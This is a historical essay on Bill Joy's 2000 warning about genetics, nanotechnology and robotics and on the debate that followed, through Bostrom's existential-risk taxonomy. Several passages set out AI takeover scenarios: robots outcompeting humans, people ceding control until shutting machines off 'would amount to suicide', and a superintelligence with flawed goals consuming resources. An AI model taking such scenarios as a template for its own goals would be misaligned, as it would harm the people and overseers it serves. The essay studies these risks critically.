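# Bill Joy and the public debate on technology and human extinction, 1999–2003

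## What Kurzweil predicted and what Joy warned of

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could cause human extinction in the 21st century, and argued that people should give up some of this work. The essay drew wide press coverage and many rebuttals. Within three years, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees had each published an attempt to define such risks and estimate their size.

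At Berkeley in the 1970s, Joy wrote software that grew into a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and at Sun he helped design three families of microprocessor. Karin (2000), then director of a US supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee. Joy's alarm began with Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind and built companies around music synthesizers and speech recognition. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out in 1999.

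### The forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that an evolutionary process speeds up exponentially because each advance supplies the means for the next. He counts technology as such a process. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he reports that the number of computer calculations per second that a thousand dollars could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the late 1990s.

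Kurzweil credits the brain with 100 billion neurons, about a thousand connections for each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 1997, $2,000 worth of specialised neural chips could perform about 2 × 10⁹. The brain's figure is ten million times higher, a difference of a little over 23 doublings, so at one doubling a year the chips would match it around 2020. For an ordinary personal computer, which costs more for the same amount of this work, he gives 2025.

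Kurzweil then extends the curve to predict that by 2029 a thousand dollars will buy the computing capacity of about a thousand human brains, and that machines will claim to be conscious and people will largely believe them. By 2099, he predicts, there will be no clear distinction between humans and computers.

If Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed is a thousand times too high, the date moves by only ten years. The doubling time matters far more. With a doubling every two years instead of every year, the same gap closes in the 2040s. These calculations cover only hardware. Kurzweil says an intelligent machine also needs the right formulas and a store of knowledge. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he calls processing power necessary but not sufficient, and expects the software to be largely mastered by 2029. Kurzweil himself marked 89 of 108 predictions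 from the 1999 book "entirely correct" by the end of 2009, but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls the scoring difficult and contentious.

Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics programme, set later dates and was blunter about what would follow. Moravec (1999) predicted in *Robot* that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2040 and exceed it by 2050. The book's argument from ecology caught Joy's attention. Moravec wrote that species almost never survive meeting superior competitors. After the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals with only slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials in a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people, competing with one another for matter,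 energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

This could happen without any robot wishing anyone harm, because competition among robot industries could push the price of necessities beyond what people can afford. Moravec added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robot industries and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. The comparison with marsupials leaves out ownership. Moravec's argument requires the robots, or the firms they run, to trade on their own account, because a robot that belongs to somebody earns money for its owner. Moravec did not mourn the outcome. He called intelligent machines "children of our minds" and thought people would want such children to outdo them.

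### A hotel bar and a passage by the Unabomber

Joy met Kurzweil by chance in the autumn of 1998. Both had spoken at Telecosm, a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder, and Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that humans were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered sentient robots science fiction, and he was shaken to hear someone he respected treat them as a near-term prospect. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of the book.

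A long quotation in it troubled Joy most. It starts by assuming that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, then divides into two cases.

In the first scenario, the machines make their own decisions. Nobody can guess how they would behave, so humanity would be at their mercy. People would let machines decide more and more because the machines decided better, without intending to hand over power and without the machines seizing it. Eventually, running society would become too complex for human minds, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

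In the other case, humans keep control, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems. The elite no longer needs anyone's labour, so most people are superfluous. A ruthless elite might kill them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. A soft-hearted one might keep everybody healthy, busy with hobbies and psychologically adjusted, but with the status of domestic animals.

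The book reveals only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

Kurzweil, too, admitted that he agreed with a surprising amount of Kaczynski's manifesto, but he disagreed with its remedy. He wrote that there was too little nature left to return to, and too many people. He thought the gains from technology were worth the risk, but said this was a belief he could not easily demonstrate. Joy therefore disagreed with Kurzweil less than it may seem. Kurzweil had already described runaway nanomachines and had judged deliberate attacks with them a bigger danger than accidents. Joy thought Kurzweil understated how likely a bad outcome was.

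### Joy's argument, step by step

Over the following year Joy tried the quotations out on friends. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made of single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, to run into physical limits around 2010, but now he expected it to continue for another 30 years.

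Joy tried out a short version of his argument on 2 October 1999 in a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the Academy published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The talk already includes the millionfold growth in computing and the worry that small groups could use the new technologies. Self-replication and relinquishment, which are central to the Wired essay, are less developed or absent. The talk mentions self-replication only through fictional examples, runaway nanotechnology in a Kurt Vonnegut novel and the Borg of *Star Trek*, and it calls for discussion without proposing to give anything up.

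That case begins with computing power. Joy wrote that by 2030 manufacturers would probably be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every 18 months, a slower pace than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil put the computers of the late 1990s at roughly a millionth of the brain's complexity, so a millionfold gain would close the gap. Joy thought that an intelligent robot was possible by 2030 and that a robot species would be only a small step beyond it.

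Joy's forecast is odd given his experience. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, still found it fragile, and had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. He took this as a reason to expect intelligent machines to turn out badly, but it is at least as good a reason to expect them to arrive late.

Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he shortened to GNR, had self-replication in common, the ability of an organism or machine to make copies of itself. Living cells already copy themselves, and genetic engineers work with the cell's own machinery. A robot clever enough to design robots could copy itself too. In nanotechnology the replicator would be the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine, described by the engineer Eric Drexler, that builds things atom by atom and might build another assembler. Drexler had warned that tough artificial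 "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists use the name "gray goo" for this scenario, in which self-copying assemblers run out of control and consume living matter.

A short calculation shows why Joy put so much emphasis on machines that copy themselves. If each machine builds one copy of itself in time *T*, one machine becomes 2^(*t*/*T*) machines after time *t*. Suppose, for illustration, that *T* is one hour and that each machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium.

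| Doublings | Time elapsed | Number of machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | about 1,000 | a billionth of a gram |
| 40 | 1 day 16 hours | about 1 trillion | about 1 gram |
| 80 | 3 days 8 hours | about 10²⁴ | about 1 million tonnes |
| 100 | 4 days 4 hours | about 10³⁰ | about 1 trillion tonnes |

The last figure is roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth. A factory that made one such machine an hour, with no copying, would have made a hundred in the same four days. The size of the first release barely matters, since starting with a thousand machines instead of one saves only ten hours. Likewise, destroying 99.9 per cent of the machines delays their growth by only ten hours. A bomb, by contrast, "is blown up only once", as Joy put it, and the harm it does stays in proportion to what somebody built.

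The formula holds only while every copy can find raw material and energy and get rid of its heat. Bacteria in a laboratory flask can double in less than an hour, but food shortages and predators keep them from overrunning the planet. To escape those limits, Drexler's replicators would have to be tougher than any living thing and able to use a wider range of materials. Joy gives no doubling time or energy budget for them, so he relies on Drexler's claim about how fast the catastrophe would happen.

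Joy then considered who could do the damage. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to need large programmes. Joy thought individuals could use GNR technologies because they would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. His example was Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, maddened by the murder of his family, releases a selective plague. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. The claim had some support for genetic engineering in 2000, since the techniques were on sale. Nobody could check it for assemblers, because nobody had built one, and Joy himself put the enabling breakthrough up to 20 years away.

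Companies were also developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) for profit. Governments had made the weapons of the 20th century in their own laboratories, where they could keep results secret and, in principle, stop the work. No one had that control over GNR research, and firms don't make money by publicising dangers. Each advance looks sensible on its own, but their power accumulates. Joy compared this to the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany's defeat, largely, he thought, because of momentum. A worldwide market would be even harder to stop than a project with one director and one purpose.

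Joy considers two alternatives to stopping, which are settling space before disaster strikes and building shields. He asks who would be responsible for the billions left behind on Earth, and whether the settlers would take the danger with them. Drexler had imagined an active shield made of nanomachines that would work as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replies that it could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. This is the least developed part of the essay. Joy's objection to Drexler's shield is specific, but he says little more about genetics and robotics than that similar difficulties apply, though medicine has long defended people against natural replicators. His conclusion requires that no adequate defence exist in any of the three fields.

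The remaining option is relinquishment, which means giving up the development of certain technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. Joy knew this would trouble scientists, but argued that even open inquiry must give way if it puts everyone in clear danger of extinction. He quoted estimates of that danger from the philosopher John Leslie and from Kurzweil. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. In Joy's account, the Americans saw that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so inventing them would arm the country's own enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed.

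Joy argued that relinquishment would require verification on an unprecedented scale, both at physical sites and in cyberspace. He conceded that this would reduce privacy and the protection of trade secrets, and suggested new protections for intellectual property in return. He also wanted scientists and engineers to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

The precedent supports a narrower proposal than Joy's. The United States gave up biological weapons by ending its own government's programmes, and biologists continued to study germs. Joy wanted to limit knowledge itself, in fields where he admitted that commercial and military uses are not separate. He also never said which lines of research should end.

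### Accident, misuse and replacement

Joy runs three dangers together, and they do not need the same premises.

An accident, such as gray goo escaping from a laboratory, depends almost entirely on self-replication, because spilled material that cannot copy itself does not increase. Commercial haste makes accidents more likely, but it does not matter whether lone individuals can obtain the technology, since even a careful company with a large plant can have an accident. An accident also does not require a machine as intelligent as a person.

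Knowledge-enabled mass destruction is a form of misuse. It requires that the means be cheap and widely known, and self-replication then allows one malicious person to cause a general catastrophe. An engineered plague would need neither assemblers nor intelligent robots, so this danger remains even if Joy was wrong about computing in 2030 and Drexler was wrong about nanotechnology. It is also the hardest of the three dangers for relinquishment to address. Rules that nearly every laboratory obeys would prevent nearly every accident, but one determined person who ignored them could still cause a plague.

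The danger that first alarmed Joy in the hotel bar, that machines would replace people, has little to do with the central part of his argument. This danger depends on the forecast growth in computing power, on software that the forecast leaves out, and on commercial competition, which drives both the market Moravec described and the gradual dependence on machines that Kaczynski described. It does not require individuals with dangerous knowledge, and it scarcely requires self-replication, because ordinary factories could build the robots. Joy's remedy also suits it poorly. The oath he proposed would bind scientists not to build weapons of mass destruction or their knowledge-enabled successors, but an engineer could design a machine to do someone's job better without breaking it.

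## How the press and the critics answered Joy

Joel Garreau's *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (2000) reported the warning in the *Washington Post* on Sunday 12 March 2000, two days before Joy's *Wired* essay went online. John Markoff (2000) followed in the *New York Times* on Monday, and Canada's *Globe and Mail* published *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) on Tuesday. Karin noted that Joy repeated the argument on CNN and at Aspen Institute forums, and in May he took it to Harvard. In November the media magazine *Brill's Content* put him on its list of influential people. In *Bill Joy's Fears*, Kilty (2000) described reading the essay because of that list and being disappointed.

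Joy's standing explains much of the attention his warnings received. Markoff observed that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Garreau quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who called Joy "the adult in the room". Joy had written a cheerful cover article on digital wonders for the 6 March issue of *Fortune*. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) thought the warnings were not entirely new and compared their reception to the notice George Soros, the currency speculator, got for mildly criticizing capitalism.

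Joy told Garreau that he meant to evoke Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The comparison is awkward because Einstein wrote privately to a man who could act and wanted American research to go faster, since Germany might build a bomb first, while Joy wrote for a magazine and wanted research to stop. When Garreau asked how he would personally stop it, Joy said that Sun had always struggled with being an ethical innovator, then added, "We are tool builders. I'm trailing off here."

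*Wired* printed readers' letters in its July issue. The libertarian magazine *Reason* was harsher. It ran Virginia Postrel's reply, *Joy, to the World* (2000), under the line "A techno-celebrity's childish manifesto".

The best-attended debate took place at Stanford on 1 April. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, gathered three main speakers and five panellists to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, by the panellist Kevin Kelly, lists Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and the computer scientist John Holland among the participants. About a thousand people came, and Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) reported that Joy's call for limits was popular with the audience but did not convince his fellow scientists. The speakers could dispute whether to welcome intelligent machines,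 but Hofstadter had invited nobody who held that intelligence requires a biological brain. Searle, who had argued with Kurzweil in the hotel bar, was not on the panel.

On 10 April, Salon asked Joy whether anyone had allayed his fears. He said no, and that there wasn't much dispute about his analysis of the problem. On 13 April, two researchers disputed most of that analysis.

### Whether anyone could build the machines

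John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied society and technology at Berkeley, complained in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Joy had gone in this way from laboratory peptides (short protein fragments) that copy themselves to a robot species, and from computer simulations of nanotechnology to nanotechnology out of control. Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle, working with Brown and Duguid at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had produced simulations suggesting that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had laid out a detailed route from the simulations to a working device.

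They were more dismissive of robots. They argued that machines could not learn "in any significant way", and that the designers of talking machines had found ways to avoid the full complexity of human language. Computer science, in their view, was about as far as ever from matching the learning, language and common sense of a five-year-old. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, added that experts at a robotics conference at MIT had collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. The question set no date, so the score is better evidence of the experts' confidence than of what robots will do.

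Other computer scientists questioned Joy's step from fast hardware to intelligence. In a letter that *Wired* printed in *Letters to the Editor*, Davies pointed out that much advanced AI research did not even tax existing computers, and said the bottleneck was people's understanding of intelligence. Michael Dertouzos of MIT made a similar objection in *Technology Review*. In the passages that appear in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he denied that faster chips would become smarter, let alone copy themselves. Raj Reddy, who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* that he did not see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, accepted that the future might be dark but thought Joy's reasoning about robots could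 not show that it would be. He was more afraid of what people might do with robots.

Even Moravec described modest machines when he spoke at Stanford. In the transcript, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he recalls a robot cart that took about five hours to cross 30 metres of cluttered room in 1979. By 2000 an affordable computer could run a billion instructions a second, which he rated at about the level of a guppy. He planned to have a vacuum cleaner before 2010 that could map a house by itself. He expected general-purpose robots to follow, first about as capable as a lizard, then as a mouse, then able to rehearse their actions in simulation. Abstract reasoning would come last, after 30 or 40 years.

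Kurzweil often found himself defending Joy on feasibility. He accused the sceptics of assuming that progress would continue at its present pace, whereas he thought the pace doubled about every ten years, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The sum works if each decade runs at the rate reached by its end. Ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. It is less clear what these years measure, since progress in general has no unit. The argument also doesn't answer Davies or Dertouzos, who doubted that better computers would be enough and had not claimed that computers would improve slowly.

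In 2026 the doubts about language and learning look plainly wrong. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, converse on almost any subject, write working software and prove new theorems. Companies spend far more on them than the billions Reddy thought society would refuse to spend. Davies was partly right, because researchers did need new ideas, but the ideas that worked also needed far more computing power than anyone had in 2000. Abstract reasoning is well ahead of housework, which is nearly the reverse of the order Moravec predicted. Brown and Duguid's caution about nanotechnology has held up much better. Nobody has built Drexler's general-purpose assembler. Researchers have made small DNA structures that copy themselves, but only in solutions stocked with ready-made parts.

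### Limits on runaway copying

Brown and Duguid replied that even if somebody built a replicator, copying would never depend on the replicator alone, and they used Thomas Malthus as a cautionary example. In 1798 Malthus argued that population grows by multiplication and food supply only by addition. If population doubles every 25 years and food supply grows by its starting amount in the same period, then after two centuries population is 256 times its starting level and food supply only nine times. By 2000 the world's population had grown about sixfold. The calculation was correct, but the conditions it assumed changed as farming became far more productive and people in cities had smaller families.

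Their example from nature was an Australasian seaweed that escaped from aquarium outlets and spread over the sea floor off France and California because it had found a suitable niche with no predators. They argued that artificial replicators would be more fragile, at least at first. They quoted Merkle, who wrote that such systems function only in carefully controlled artificial environments, and that designing one that worked even there was hard enough. People could therefore control a replicator by controlling what it depends on.

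In April 2000, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated how quickly self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere, a scenario known as gray goo. The replicators would give off heat as they worked, and he assumed they would release about 100 million joules for every kilogram of living matter they converted. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C, which he took to be near the threshold for prompt detection, would need roughly 20 months. Faster ones would produce more heat and be detectable sooner.

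At 100 million joules a kilogram, a trillion tonnes of dry living matter would yield 10²³ joules of heat. Over 20 months, that averages about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than a hundred times the power that humanity used in 2000. If the machines doubled every hour instead, half of the heat would come in the final hour, at about a hundred times the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight. It is hard to see how the machines could keep working in that heat.

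Freitas's result makes a quick and secret catastrophe very unlikely, but detecting the machines would not be enough to stop them. If they doubled every hour, their heat would equal humanity's whole power use only about 20 hours before the catastrophe was complete. Defenders would have to find local hot spots much earlier and have something ready to use against the machines.

None of this helps much with an engineered plague. A virus can kill a great many people with very little matter, so it gives off no telltale heat, and its natural environment is the human body. Brown and Duguid answered that an overly efficient virus kills its host and destroys its means of spreading. Moravec, who was no ally of Joy's, told the Stanford audience that this holds only in the long run. He said that in the short run a pathogen can mutate and become incredibly virulent, and that this happens all the time.

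### Whether society could steer technology

Brown and Duguid thought Joy saw nothing that would slow the new technologies because he looked only at the technologies themselves. Nuclear power had grown far more slowly than forecast. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household atomic power and cars that ran on a uranium plant the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but the actual number was around 100. The forecasts had left out protest, regulation, accidents, cost and rival fuel producers, all of which slowed construction.

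Their more recent example was genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s the industry seemed unstoppable, but within a few years European groups had put legal and political obstacles in its way, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, but the cleanup cost the company hundreds of millions after StarLink turned up in other grain.

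These cases show that commercial momentum, which Joy had called even harder to stop than the Manhattan Project, can fail suddenly. They are weaker evidence that misuse can be stopped. A power station is large, expensive and easy to find, and a farmer needs somebody to buy the crop, but a person who wants to release a plague needs no official approval or customers. Joy made much the same distinction in the Salon interview, where he said that companies worried him less than the prospect of giving everybody the power to do great harm.

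He also listed seven ways in which the new technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear ones. Four were already in the essay: rapid progress, self-replication, commercial control and easy access for individuals. The others were that nobody could call back a deadly release, that the technologies blurred the line between machines and life, and that their results were hard to foresee. Self-replication and easy access are the strongest points against Brown and Duguid, because together they put the danger beyond the control of the institutions that restrained nuclear power. Speed is a weaker point, since public opposition had caught up with genetically modified crops in about a year.

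Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them. But anyone who looks back on predictions of human extinction belongs to a species that survived, so they could hardly find one that came true. Brown and Duguid avoided this mistake. They thought that warnings like Joy's could help prevent what they predicted by getting people to act, and that society could not ignore a new warning merely because earlier ones had failed.

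### Whether relinquishment could work

Most critics who accepted the danger still rejected Joy's remedy, a worldwide ban. Moravec argued from Joy's own premises that if the technologies need no special materials and people can develop them on a small scale, the possibility of stopping them is "essentially zero". Joy needed the technology to be easy enough for one malicious person to use, yet controllable enough for the ban to hold. He could reply that research is harder than copying, so stopping the first discovery might be feasible even when stopping its spread is not. That would require acting before anybody knew which discoveries were dangerous.

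Joy wanted people to judge technologies that did not exist yet, and Dertouzos doubted that anyone could. People still cannot agree, he wrote, whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. But a regulator can forbid one especially dangerous use of a technology without judging the technology as a whole.

In his essay, Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would deny treatment to the sick and drive the work underground, leaving it to the least responsible people. He supported narrower limits. One was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, asking nanotechnologists not to develop devices that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which replicators must receive their instructions from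 a secure central server, so copying stops if the operators stop the transmission. The method does not work for ordinary biology because living cells carry their own instructions.

Such designs would make accidents less likely but would not stop a builder from leaving the safeguard out. For that case Kurzweil relied on regulation, surveillance and defensive technology. He took computer viruses as his model, estimating that they did damage worth less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of the computers and networks that carried them, because defences had developed alongside them. Joy drew the opposite lesson in the same year. The Harvard Crimson reported his warning that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" as easily as someone had just distributed the "I Love You" virus, which affected computers worldwide. Kurzweil granted that computer viruses were not usually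 deadly and argued that people would defend themselves much harder against something that was. Still, an owner can wipe an infected computer and restore its files, so a defence against a computer virus can come late and still be useful.

Max More, a philosopher who promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, wanted technology to advance faster. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he compared Joy's case to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet because it requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment would be the rational choice if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction and required little sacrifice. He argued that neither condition held. Six billion people would not all comply, and if only the responsible ones did, the most powerful tools would go to the people most likely to misuse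 them. The losses would include everyone whom the abandoned medicines might have saved.

Max More's argument about partial compliance depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Moving quickly makes sense if open societies can turn each advance into protection, but if attack is much easier than defence, it gives attackers better tools. More offers no evidence on this, and he dismisses genetic engineering, where the question was most pressing, as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. His second argument does not depend on evidence about risk. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he valued knowledge and growth above mere survival.

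George Gilder, whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, objected on political grounds. Writing with Richard Vigilante in *The American Spectator* in 2001, he treated relinquishment as an opening for government control of technology. The physicist Freeman Dyson was gentler in *The Future Needs Us!*, published in the *New York Review of Books* in 2003. Dyson took the biological dangers seriously, but he recalled John Milton's argument against the licensing of books, that censors could not suppress harmful books without suppressing good ones too. He preferred the kind of temporary, voluntary relinquishment that biologists chose in the 1970s, when they paused some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules.

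Joy cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, but what happened next weakens his case. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed such weapons on an enormous scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, described the programme in *Biohazard* in 1999, the year before Joy's essay. He had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former sites in 1991.

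Joy had reasoned that if a country declines to invent a weapon, its enemies have nothing to copy. The Soviet government built the weapons anyway. Joy could fairly answer that the treaty had no inspectors and that he had asked for verification on an unprecedented scale. But the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and outsiders failed to establish its extent for most of two decades, whereas Joy's inspectors would have to find a few people in an ordinary laboratory.

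Joy was more specific about remedies in a *Washington Post* op-ed in 2000. Besides the scientists' oath, he proposed an international body to examine the dangers in public, and strict liability that would force companies to insure themselves against the harm their products might do. He wanted to put knowledge too dangerous for the market under international control, and to relinquish only what was too dangerous for anyone to have. These proposals were much closer to Kurzweil's position than the essay had been. Insurance would at least make companies pay for taking risks with other people's lives, but it can't put a workable price on extinction, because no one would survive to file a claim. It also wouldn't restrain lone attackers, because they don't buy insurance.

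In Salon, Joy had also raised the idea of a patent that the government would keep secret, so that a company could profit from studying a virus without publishing everything about it. He admitted that he did not see how anyone could enforce a patent that other people were not allowed to read, and said the idea reminded him of Kafka. Yet he insisted that something had to be restricted, whether people's actions, the information or the tools. He thought any action was a very long way off, and hoped that nobody would make the breakthrough to "wild self-replication" in the meantime.

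## How Bostrom and Rees defined and estimated the risk

Joy and his critics argued about whether a catastrophe was possible and whether anyone could prevent it, but they said much less about what would count as one or how likely it was. Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, took up both of these neglected questions in a paper, and presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. He discussed it with Joy, among others. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, followed in 2003 with a book for general readers, *Our Final Century*, sold in the United States as *Our Final Hour*.

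### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each person would suffer. A risk is endurable if people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it. It is terminal if it kills them or ruins their prospects for good. His examples fill a grid:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
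|---|---|---|
| Personal | your car is stolen | death |
| Local | recession in a country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A ten-year Nazi-style world regime would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could recover. A limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify either.

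Joy feared for the human species, but Bostrom's definition covers any intelligent life that began on Earth. If robots replaced people, as Moravec expected, whether that counted as a disaster would depend on whether the robots' world contained what is worth having. A permanent halt to technology would count as a disaster even if everyone lived comfortably, because Bostrom thought humanity's potential included becoming "posthuman", with far greater intellect and much longer lives. Joy never asked for a complete halt, but under Bostrom's definition it could not be the safe choice. Readers who do not want a posthuman future will define the disaster differently.

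Bostrom also makes the risk depend on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but he still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody was sure of that yet.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes, with names that partly echo T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends. A bang is a fairly sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate, and all-out nuclear war is the familiar example. In a crunch, people survive but never reach posthumanity. This could happen if civilisation collapsed after using up the easily extracted coal and oil that a second industrial revolution would need.

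A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a small part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagines an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, that makes itself more and more intelligent and stops anyone else from doing the same. In a whimper, which takes much longer, competition might favour those who do without play or other unproductive pleasures, until nobody is left who enjoys anything.

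Bostrom ranked eleven kinds of bang roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The third was that people live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. Badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than people, came fourth, just ahead of engineered disease. Gray goo, the accident that had attracted much of the attention in Joy's essay, was only sixth. Engineers could prevent it by avoiding self-replication or by making the machines depend on a chemical not found in nature. Bostrom saw less protection against deliberate misuse, because he thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to design than a defence against it.

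Bostrom's account of superintelligence adds to the dangers Joy described because it requires only a mistake in the machine's goals, not economic competition or a gradual surrender of decisions to machines. A superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked. Bostrom also lists a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, since its faulty goals might shape a posthuman world instead of causing extinction. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely.

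The ranking does not follow the strength of the evidence. He placed nanotechnology four places above disease, though he had only designs and arguments to support it. For disease he could cite an experiment in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly.

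### Acting without a second chance

Brown and Duguid had described how accidents, protests and costs changed the course of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. People can make such corrections only if they survive the failure. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Human habits and institutions, he argued, developed in response to dangers that recurred many times, such as epidemics, wars and poisonous foods. Nor did he expect markets to reduce these risks adequately, since whoever reduces them benefits everyone, including people not yet born, but can charge hardly any of them. He noted that smaller disasters can be instructive, as when minor meteor impacts help in estimating the chance of large ones, but he saw no such precedent for most of the serious risks.

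Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Under Maxipok, a cautious policy with modest prosperity and a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster would be better than a bolder one with great wealth and an 85 per cent chance. Bostrom contrasted this with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because extinction is possible whatever people do, maximin implies that everyone should enjoy themselves as though extinction were certain.

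Maxipok gives no way to choose among okay outcomes, and Bostrom conceded that morality has other aims. But it partly addresses Max More's complaint that relinquishment put survival above knowledge and growth, because under it permanent stagnation does not count as an okay outcome.

Like Joy's critics, Bostrom doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could prevent every breach. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can still protect the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying machines could be fatal. He therefore suggested trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, an approach he called differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that would mean supporting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying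 biological weapons. In nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers can attack.

This requires less of governments than relinquishment does, since a delay can be useful even if it is only temporary. But someone has to distinguish protective research from dangerous research in advance, which can be difficult. The mousepox work, for example, began as pest control.

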